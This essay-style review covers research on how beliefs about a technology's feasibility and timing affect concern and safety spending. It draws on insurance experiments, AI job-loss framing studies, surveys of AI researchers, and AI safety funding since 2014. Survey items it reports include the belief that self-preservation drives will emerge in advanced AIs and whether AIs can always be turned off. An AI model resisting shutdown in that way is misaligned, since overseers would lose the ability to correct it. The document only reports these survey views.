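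Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), found a similar split when large sums were at stake and the probabilities were much smaller. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. If officials differ in the same way, a government's spending on protection against an unlikely danger may depend more on who is in charge than on the danger's probability.

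### Why some people pay nothing

Slovic and colleagues suggested two explanations for their results. One is that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Losing the farm costs 125 times as much as the small loss, but if it feels only fifty times as bad, a player will be more willing to risk it. The other explanation is that people have a threshold of concern, a probability below which they refuse to protect themselves against a loss. The threshold explains the bids of zero better, because someone who feels large losses less keenly would still pay something to avoid them.

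Limited attention is one possible reason for a threshold. Kunreuther and Slovic wrote that people have a "finite reservoir of concern", and that anyone who worried about every improbable threat would have no time for a productive life. When they asked volunteers and homeowners about their insurance decisions, both groups said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards. Slovic and colleagues give falling elevators and bursting dams as examples of threats that people ignore so they can go about their lives. If limited attention does explain the threshold, it should rise when people have more to worry about, so a technology could fall below it without becoming less likely.

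*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) explains the threshold by the time and effort it takes to find out the true odds. Suppose a homeowner can pay £200 for insurance against a flood that would do £100,000 of damage. The homeowner thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk of a flood is 1 in 1,000, which would make the insurance worth £100, and a 25% chance that it is 1 in 250, which would make it worth £400. On average the insurance is worth £175, which is less than its price, so it is not worth buying without more information. Finding out the true risk has a 25% chance of showing that the insurance is worth £200 more than its price, so the information is worth £50. If getting it would take more than £50 worth of the homeowner's time, it makes sense to stay uninsured and not look into it, though to an observer the homeowner seems to be treating the flood as impossible.

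This can't explain why volunteers bid nothing in the laboratory, where researchers told them the exact odds. It is more plausible outside the laboratory. Kunreuther and Slovic describe interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. Many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do, and a significant number knew nothing about the insurance on offer or were wrong about its terms. A surprisingly large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid after a disaster, so they were not simply relying on the government.

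The two accounts lead to different expectations about governments. A study of whether a technology can work costs about the same whether the technology threatens one building or a whole country, so the cost should deter a ministry much less than a homeowner. But a large budget does not give a minister more hours in the day. If attention is the main constraint, a government could ignore a danger that it could easily afford to investigate.

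The interviews also pointed to a motive that has little to do with probability. Many people saw insurance as an investment and felt they had wasted their money if they never made a claim. They preferred to insure against common losses because they were more likely to get something back. Cotton-Barratt expected people to feel the same way about safety research on a scenario that never happens.

### When people overreact

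There is also good evidence that people give small probabilities too much weight. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, according to which people choose as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than they are. Someone who treats a 1% chance of losing £1,000 as a 4% chance might pay up to £40 for insurance worth £10. Such people would prepare too much for an improbable technology. The high bidders in McClelland and colleagues' experiment behaved as prospect theory predicts, but the people who bid nothing did not.

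*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) describes research finding that people often give a rare event too much weight when someone tells them its probability. They tend to give it too little when they learn about it from experience, because most of the time nothing happens. People also sometimes discard very unlikely outcomes before comparing their options. Slovic and colleagues argued that drivers learn from experience not to wear seat belts, since every safe trip rewards them for not bothering. Similarly, each year in which nobody builds a feared device may make people more confident that nobody will, even if engineers are making steady progress.

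Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), described in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), volunteers imagined facing either a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty, and stated how much they would pay to avoid it. The median volunteer would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, which is less than one and a half times as much for a risk 99 times as large. For the $20 penalty, volunteers would pay 18 times as much to avoid the larger risk.

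Sunstein and Zeckhauser found something similar when they asked law students how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. When the question only mentioned cancer, the median student would pay $25 to eliminate a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and $100 to eliminate a risk of 1 in 100,000. When the question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $200 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger one. The groups were small, some with fewer than twenty students, and the payments were hypothetical, but the medians were the same at Chicago and Harvard.

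Sunstein points out that people who neglect probability may also treat a real risk as if it didn't exist. Whether they overreact to a danger or ignore it then depends largely on whether it worries them. In the experiment by Schade and colleagues, worry influenced what people would pay much more than their own probability estimates did. When the researchers gave only vague odds, making the loss a thousand times more likely had almost no effect. *Low-probability insurance decisions*, an earlier paper by Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, also found that concern mattered more than estimated probability when the odds were uncertain.

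In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002) asked experts and non-experts about a range of risks. People who worried more were more in favor of action, and their worry depended largely on how likely they thought the harm was. Experts gave lower probabilities than non-experts. These findings are what one would expect if judging something infeasible reduces concern about it. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some people may have judged a risk more likely because they were already worried about it.

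People tend to ignore a small risk when they have lived with it for years without harm, consider only a short period, or have other things to think about. They tend to exaggerate it when someone has described it vividly or a recent disaster is fresh in their minds. Sunstein notes that sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. A technology that does not exist yet has caused no disasters for people to remember, so most people will probably ignore its risks unless someone describes them vividly.

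If people are insensitive to differences between small probabilities, it may not matter much whether advisers tell a minister that a device has a 1% or a 5% chance of working, but telling the minister that it is impossible could have a much larger effect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think people will pay too much to reduce a dreaded risk from 0.1% to zero, which suggests that people care a lot about eliminating a risk entirely. An expert who says "impossible" when the evidence supports only "very unlikely" could therefore remove most of the concern.

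### Describing a risk over a longer period

Describing a risk over a longer period can lift it above someone's threshold for concern. Slovic and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a death, a chance too small to worry most drivers. But over 50 years and 40,000 trips, a person had about a 1% chance of dying in a crash and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. They gave 79 people, mostly students, the figures for either one trip or a lifetime. About 10% of the single-trip group expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

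The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the numbers, because each group also read an argument. The group shown figures for one trip read that seat belts were unnecessary, while the group shown lifetime figures read that seat belts were important. The researchers recorded only what people expected to do, and doubted whether those intentions would last through years of safe driving.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether stating a risk over a longer period has a lasting effect on people's choices. They ran six high-stakes experiments in which volunteers chose between a sure small loss and a chance of a large one. A 1% chance of a flood each year is a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years, the length of a typical mortgage. The researchers expected people to choose protection more often when they saw the larger figure. Participants did, and the effect was just as large when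 they made the choice repeatedly and saw the outcome each time. But people became less sensitive to the size of the probability when it covered a longer period, which limits what this technique can achieve.

The same technique could change how people respond to forecasts of when a technology will arrive. If a device that engineers agree is feasible has a 2% chance of appearing in any given year, it has a 45% chance of appearing within 30 years. A minister who ignores the first figure may take the second seriously. But the technique works much less well on doubts about feasibility. If there is a 95% chance that the device can never work, the chance that it will appear can't exceed 5% over any period. Considering a longer period gives people who think a technology is impossible no reason to change their minds.

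### Telling people when AI will arrive

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, is the most direct test of beliefs about timing. It randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted "transformative AI" that would cause widespread job losses, and each was given a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the survey took place in March 2024, and the predictions covered professions from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

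Menon and Zhang found that earlier dates did not generally increase worry about job losses, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. They had drawn on *construal level theory*, according to which people think about distant events in abstract terms and near events in concrete detail. If an early date makes job losses feel more real, the 2026 group should have worried most and the 2060 group least. The three groups with a date were, as a whole, more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the group without one, but they had much the same views on policy.

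Menon and Zhang found that only the group given the 2060 date was significantly more worried than the group given no date. They suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. If so, a later date could worry people more than an earlier one, even if the earlier one would worry them more if they were certain of it. For example, someone might become 10 points more worried on some scale if they were certain AI would arrive in 2026, and 4 points more worried if they were certain of 2060. If they give the first forecast a 10% chance of being right and the second a 50% chance, the 2026 date adds 1 point and the 2060 date adds 2.

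This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not measure whether people believed the experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers some indirect support. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, but the median member of the public expected it in 2037. If the public was at least as cautious two years earlier, it would have found a forecast of mass job losses by 2026 hard to believe. Alternatively, the 2060 group may not have responded differently from the others, since a result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance.

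A more basic problem is that, according to UC Merced, reading a forecast date hardly changed when people expected job losses to happen. If the forecasts did not change people's timelines, the experiment cannot show whether such a change would affect their concern. It does show that simply announcing an early date is a poor way to persuade people. This should discourage advocates of early safety work who hope to gain support by publicising short timelines, at least if their audience is the general public.

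### When beliefs about automation do change

Zhang had more success changing beliefs in three earlier experiments that told Americans about the threat of automation, later published as *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022). Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, report that the information led workers to update their beliefs about automation. According to the Berkman Klein Center, however, it neither increased support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption nor reduced opposition to globalisation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes participants who kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater threat to jobs. These results are evidence against a strong link between believing in a danger and wanting the government to act on it.

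Golin and Rauh found a stronger connection when they made the information personal. They asked 4,284 US workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then showed some workers the average answer from people in the same occupation in an earlier survey. This was good or bad news depending on whether a worker's own estimate had been higher or lower than that average.

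Workers wanted higher taxes and a larger basic income when the figure they were given was higher than their own estimate. When it was 50 to 100 percentage points higher, the preferred average tax rate rose by 4 percentage points and the preferred basic income more than doubled. These workers were also more inclined to join a union and more supportive of government funding for retraining, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. They seem to have looked to the government or a union for protection instead of preparing themselves.

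Golin and Rauh also compared workers who had received no information. Those with no fear of automation preferred an average tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs preferred about a third. This gap is much larger than the 4-point difference in the experiment. Part of the discrepancy must arise because people do not fully believe the figures they read, but part may arise because workers who fear automation differ in other ways, such as income or political outlook. Surveys that only compare worried and unworried people may therefore exaggerate how much their beliefs matter.

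The claim that disbelief suppresses safety investment concerns people who think a danger is small, but most of these experiments tried to increase concern. Reassurance may not have an equal and opposite effect. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, most of the effects came from workers who got bad news, although workers who got good news did become less supportive of government retraining programmes. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) tested reassurance more directly by giving people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation and jobs. Golin and Rauh describe it as information that the net effect on employment was zero. It made people less worried on average, which supports the first link. But its effects on the policies they wanted depended on what they had believed beforehand, and some were in opposite directions.

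In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) varied the political message about AI, rather than the odds or the date. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious political statement saying that automation and AI would create jobs, that they would destroy jobs, or that the future was uncertain and could bring both gains and losses. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statement about uncertainty also raised it, by 4 points.

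But wanting politicians to intervene led few people to act themselves. When offered a choice of petitions on Change.org, about 43% of participants said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and uncertain statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. The uncertain statement therefore made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign a petition for it. Measuring only one of these would have given a misleading picture of how much people cared.

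Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restricting technology, such as through AI regulation or a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. A video of a working system leaves much less doubt about feasibility than a forecast does, which may make it more effective. However, nobody can make such a video until the technology exists, so it can't encourage safety investment before then.

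### From volunteers to governments

Most of the insurance experiments gave people an agreed probability, but experts on a new technology often disagree about whether it can work at all. The closest comparison is the part of Schade and colleagues' experiment that used uncertain odds, where fewer people refused to pay anything and those who did pay offered more. An open dispute among experts might therefore cause more concern than agreement that the chance is very small. But the volunteers knew that the loss was possible, and no experts told them to ignore it. Baron and colleagues found that people worried more about a risk when they believed experts understood it, which suggests that a dispute could also reduce concern by making the experts seem ignorant.

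Job losses are also a poor substitute for a catastrophe. People already have opinions about taxes and basic income that depend on much more than their beliefs about AI. Few people have firm opinions about funding research into resistant locks or quantum-resistant encryption, so new information could change their views more easily. A catastrophe is also more frightening, and frightened people may support precautions whatever the odds. But the threat of losing a job is personal, and personal information had the clearest effect in these experiments. Golin and Rauh note that when Ladreit (2022) gave people information about the whole economy, neither their view of the risk to their own occupations nor their policy views changed. Many people may likewise see a global catastrophe as a risk to the economy or the world in general rather than to themselves.

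The volunteers were also ordinary members of the public, whereas officials and funders make most decisions about early safety work. Slovic and colleagues thought the two groups saw risks differently. A driver considers one trip, on which a seat belt will almost certainly be useless, but a safety official considers millions of trips and can be sure that seat belts will save lives. This may make officials less likely to dismiss a small risk that many people face repeatedly. They have no such advantage with a new technology, because whether it will work is a single uncertain event for them as well as for the public.

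## Surveys of AI researchers and the public, and spending on AI safety

AI researchers have more influence over early safety work than most of the volunteers in these experiments, because they choose research topics, train students and advise governments. Thousands of them have answered surveys about when AI will match or surpass human abilities and how dangerous it could be. If the first two links in the chain hold, researchers who expect advanced AI late or never should be less worried than those who expect it soon, and funding for AI safety should have grown as forecasts for advanced AI moved earlier.

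### Distance as a reason not to worry

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the comparison with overpopulation on Mars at an Nvidia conference in March 2015, though he allowed that there might be killer robots in the far future. The comparison depends on having plenty of warning. A Mars settlement would take generations to become crowded, so the settlers could see the problem coming, but nobody knew whether there would be as much warning of problems with AI.

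The following year Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a group of senior researchers, to find out whether leading experts agreed. He thought the survey used in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had asked the wrong people. In that survey, which Müller and Bostrom later published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Of the 80 fellows who answered Etzioni's poll, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His article was titled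 *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

The poll had no question about whether superintelligence would be a threat. Etzioni also combined 20 people who thought it would never arrive with 54 who thought it would, some of whom may have expected it in the 2040s. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Russell had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had therefore counted as unworried at least one expert who was publicly warning about the danger. Etzioni's conclusion follows only if protective work would take less than 25 years, and the poll had no question about that either.

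### Field's survey of AI experts

In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 42% of 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements.

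These views are compatible, because the second statement doesn't mention AGI. A respondent could have been thinking of weapons or cyberattacks that use existing AI. Cal Newport similarly doubts superintelligence but worries about reckless experiments. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned also doesn't require a respondent to do anything.

Field asked for agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and compared average answers by occupation.

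| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
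| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were the least likely to think AGI was too distant to matter and the most likely to think that existing methods could produce it. This fits the first link, but the groups were very small. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from seven people, and the industry averages are consistent with 14 people. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where Field carried out the survey. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

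Academics and industry staff also differed in a way that the first link doesn't predict. Academics were slightly more likely to say that AGI was too far away, but industry staff were more likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated. With so few people, either difference could be due to chance.

Answers to Field's survey formed two clusters, divided mainly over whether AI would be dangerous once it existed. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field writes that the belief that AGI is too far away correlates highly with other beliefs, but the paper's diagram of the strongest correlations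 does not include it.

Field also reports a strong correlation between "timelines" and views on risk, but "timelines" here means when respondents thought people *should* build AGI, not when they expected it. Answers ranged from never to as fast as possible. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. People who think a machine is dangerous are likely to want it later. The correlation does not show whether expecting a machine later makes people think it is less dangerous.

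Many respondents knew little about safety research, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that self-preservation would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the subject, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is also plausible that scepticism keeps people from learning about the research, since someone who thinks AGI is far away has little reason to read about its dangers.

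Field tested whether reading could change respondents' minds by randomly assigning each of them one of four texts. Three were Russell's summary of the case for concern, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy mainly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not mention AGI, served as a baseline. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the experts were no easier to persuade than the public in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

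### Does belief in AGI go with concern about it?

The clearest correlation between seeing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and being concerned about it comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Of the respondents, 58% thought AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent research had made significant progress towards it. Among those who considered AGI an important concern, 74% saw such progress, compared with 37% of the others.

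These figures also imply that about 73% of those who saw progress considered AGI an important concern, compared with about 36% of those who did not. The first link predicts a gap of that size. But the survey deliberately left AGI undefined, and researchers may call something an important concern because it is an exciting goal. Also, 23% of respondents thought AI could plausibly transform society this century but disagreed that AGI was an important concern, so people who dismiss AGI do not necessarily expect little from AI.

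*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether researchers think AGI is feasible. In mid-2024, 51% of the 4,260 researchers surveyed agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey also asked them what worried them most about AI. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment (getting AI to act in line with human values), compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was much more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%.

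This worry was therefore about five times as common among people who believed in AGI, but roughly 95% of believers named something else. The 5% figure understates believers' concern about extinction, because it excludes anyone who was even slightly more worried about misuse. Believers were also more likely to name privacy, which has no obvious connection with AGI, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

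O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI development to go as fast as possible. This complicates the claim that disbelief holds back safety investment. Learning that a technology will work can make its benefits seem more real as well as its dangers, so doubters who are persuaded may come to favor faster development.

The AI Impacts surveys are the best source for comparing when researchers expect advanced AI with how concerned they are about it, because they ask about both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which asked 2,778 researchers about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The paper does not give the correlation between the date each researcher expected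 and the risk they saw, but anyone could calculate it from the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has published.

The paper compares researchers by where they took their first degree. Those who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, was 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. This matches the first link, but people from different regions differ in much more than their timelines. On a separate question about the overall effects of AI, the Asian group gave more weight than the North American group to extremely good outcomes and the same weight to extremely bad ones.

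People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The paper also reports that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Those figures must contain a mistake, because elsewhere the paper gives both groups a median of 5% for such outcomes. Grace and colleagues note that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned, so even the gap between 9% and 5% is hard to interpret.

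Repeated surveys allow a comparison over time. The 2016 and 2022 surveys asked mostly the same questions, though of different people.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Average probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
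| Average probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points while the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by one year, then by one point while the date moved by 13 years. The estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome fell as the expected date moved closer, but for that question respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, so doubts about feasibility shouldn't affect their answers. The extinction question didn't include that assumption, and the average answer hardly changed. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers' concern closely follows their timelines.

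The comparison has weaknesses. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, and the surveys were just over a year apart, which may be too soon for a change in timelines to affect other answers. Researchers also judged priority relative to the current level of safety research, which was growing, so a steady 70% asking for more could mean that they wanted a larger total each time.

Some researchers seem to have chosen to wait. In a 2023 survey, 54% said that alignment, as Russell had described it, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. The survey had no question about when work should begin.

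Critics have argued that these surveys leave little room for disbelief. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part, partly because respondents had to assume for some questions that human-level AI would eventually exist. When respondents were asked for a date and wrote "never", the analysis counted their answer as 100 million years. This barely affects a median, but it treats the belief that AI is infeasible as an extremely long timeline. About 85% of the invited researchers did not respond.

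The AAAI's 2025 survey separated feasibility from safety more clearly. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, it had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics. O'Donovan and colleagues note that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% held both views, so most of those who doubted the current route to AGI still cared about safety in general. But respondents were less willing to accept delays for its sake. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. The published totals do not show whether people who doubted scaling were more opposed to a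 halt than those who did not.

### Forecasters and the public

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%.

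The sceptics and the concerned group agreed about feasibility. Both put the chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100 at about 90%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave about a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a steep fall in human wellbeing, and the concerned group gave about 40%. The sceptics seem to have thought that the technology would arrive this century and that any disaster would come much later. If they are right, there will be a long warning period after the technology arrives, which would be a better reason to wait than doubting the technology. The study had only 22 participants, too few to show how common this combination of views is.

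A group with much earlier timelines was also much more worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey in which half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In Grace and colleagues' survey, where the even-odds date was 2047, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of such outcomes. The early timelines may not have caused the concern, however. Epoch AI says such views are fairly common in the AI safety community, and people may have joined that community because they were worried and adopted its timelines afterwards.

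AI experts expect more from AI than the public does, and on the whole they are also more optimistic about it, perhaps partly because of their jobs. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Experts gave an average of 8.06 and the public 7.25. In addition, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their results with a British poll. Only 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public.

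Public polls provide more evidence on whether people who are concerned about AI also support government action. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development (a correlation of 0.60) and banning its most advanced forms (0.64). Perceived risk remained the strongest predictor of both after the researchers controlled for trust in government, companies and AI, and for age, income and politics. But their analysis did not include when people expected advanced AI to arrive, so it cannot show whether timelines are related to concern. Telling a pollster that you support a ban is also easier than paying for research, and few people acted on such views in the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

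### Forecasts of arrival, from 2012 to late 2026

The forecasts that Ng and Etzioni relied on now look late to some forecasters and roughly right to others. Participants in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* series gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The group's own researchers gave their forecasts in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial and deliberate slowdown.

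The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more cautious in the spring. Their definition of AGI required a commercial system that could outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would put the overall chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057.

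| Asked in | Source | What would arrive | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | AI able to automate every occupation | 2116 |
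| 2025 | AI Futures Project participants | AI better at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI that most of the panel recognises | 2050, if before 2100 |

Forecasts of AI progress can depend more on how a question is worded than on the year it is asked. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2047 but to be able to do every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. They also gave later dates when they were given a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year. They put the date with even odds 34 years away under the first method and 17 years away under the second. An official could therefore cite the same survey to justify either waiting or starting work.

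Even when surveys use consistent wording, a long forecast can shorten too quickly for anyone to prepare. Suppose that in 2022 a safety programme needed 30 years to complete its work. That year's survey put high-level machine intelligence 38 years away, so the programme could apparently wait eight years before starting. The next survey put it 24 years away, which meant that the programme was already six years late.

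### Spending on AI safety since 2014

Nobody keeps consistent accounts of AI safety spending. Companies seldom publish what they spend on it, and they do not agree on what counts. The series below combines announcements by funders and governments with an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of total spending on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and Stephen McAleese's estimates of the number of people working full time on AI safety in 2022 and 2025.

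| Year | Safety money or staff | Capabilities and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk gives the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and it awards about $7 million to 37 research teams | Müller and Bostrom's survey has given 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | The funder Open Philanthropy grants about $5.6 million for a safety centre at Berkeley | AlphaGo beats a Go champion; AI Impacts survey gives 2061 |
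| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million over three years | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind later language models |
| 2020 | About $50 million in total | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 |
| 2022 | About 400 people | AI Impacts survey gives 2060; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | UK government announces £100 million for an AI taskforce that becomes its AI Safety Institute | OpenAI releases GPT-4; AI Impacts survey gives 2047 |
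| 2025 | About 1,100 people | Forecasters in the AI Futures Project's survey give 2030 |

Spending on AI safety rose from several million dollars a year to about $50 million while the even-odds date in the AI Impacts surveys stayed at around 2060, so researchers' average timelines can't explain the early growth. The beliefs of a few funders explain it better. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority that year, even though Karnofsky's estimate allowed up to a 90% chance that the technology would take longer than 20 years to arrive.

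In 2016, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025, sooner than Karnofsky's 20 years. Yet only 49% of them wanted society to give safety research more priority. Open Philanthropy seems to have differed from them mainly in treating a 10% chance as enough to act on, so the threshold for concern may matter more here than the judgment of feasibility.

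Advocacy came shortly before several of the increases in spending. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference and published an open letter on AI safety. Musk announced his gift the same month. In March 2023 the institute published another open letter, calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and the British government announced its taskforce in April. But the people who wrote and signed these letters already took advanced AI seriously. Advocacy may simply be how a belief in feasibility spreads from a few people to funders.

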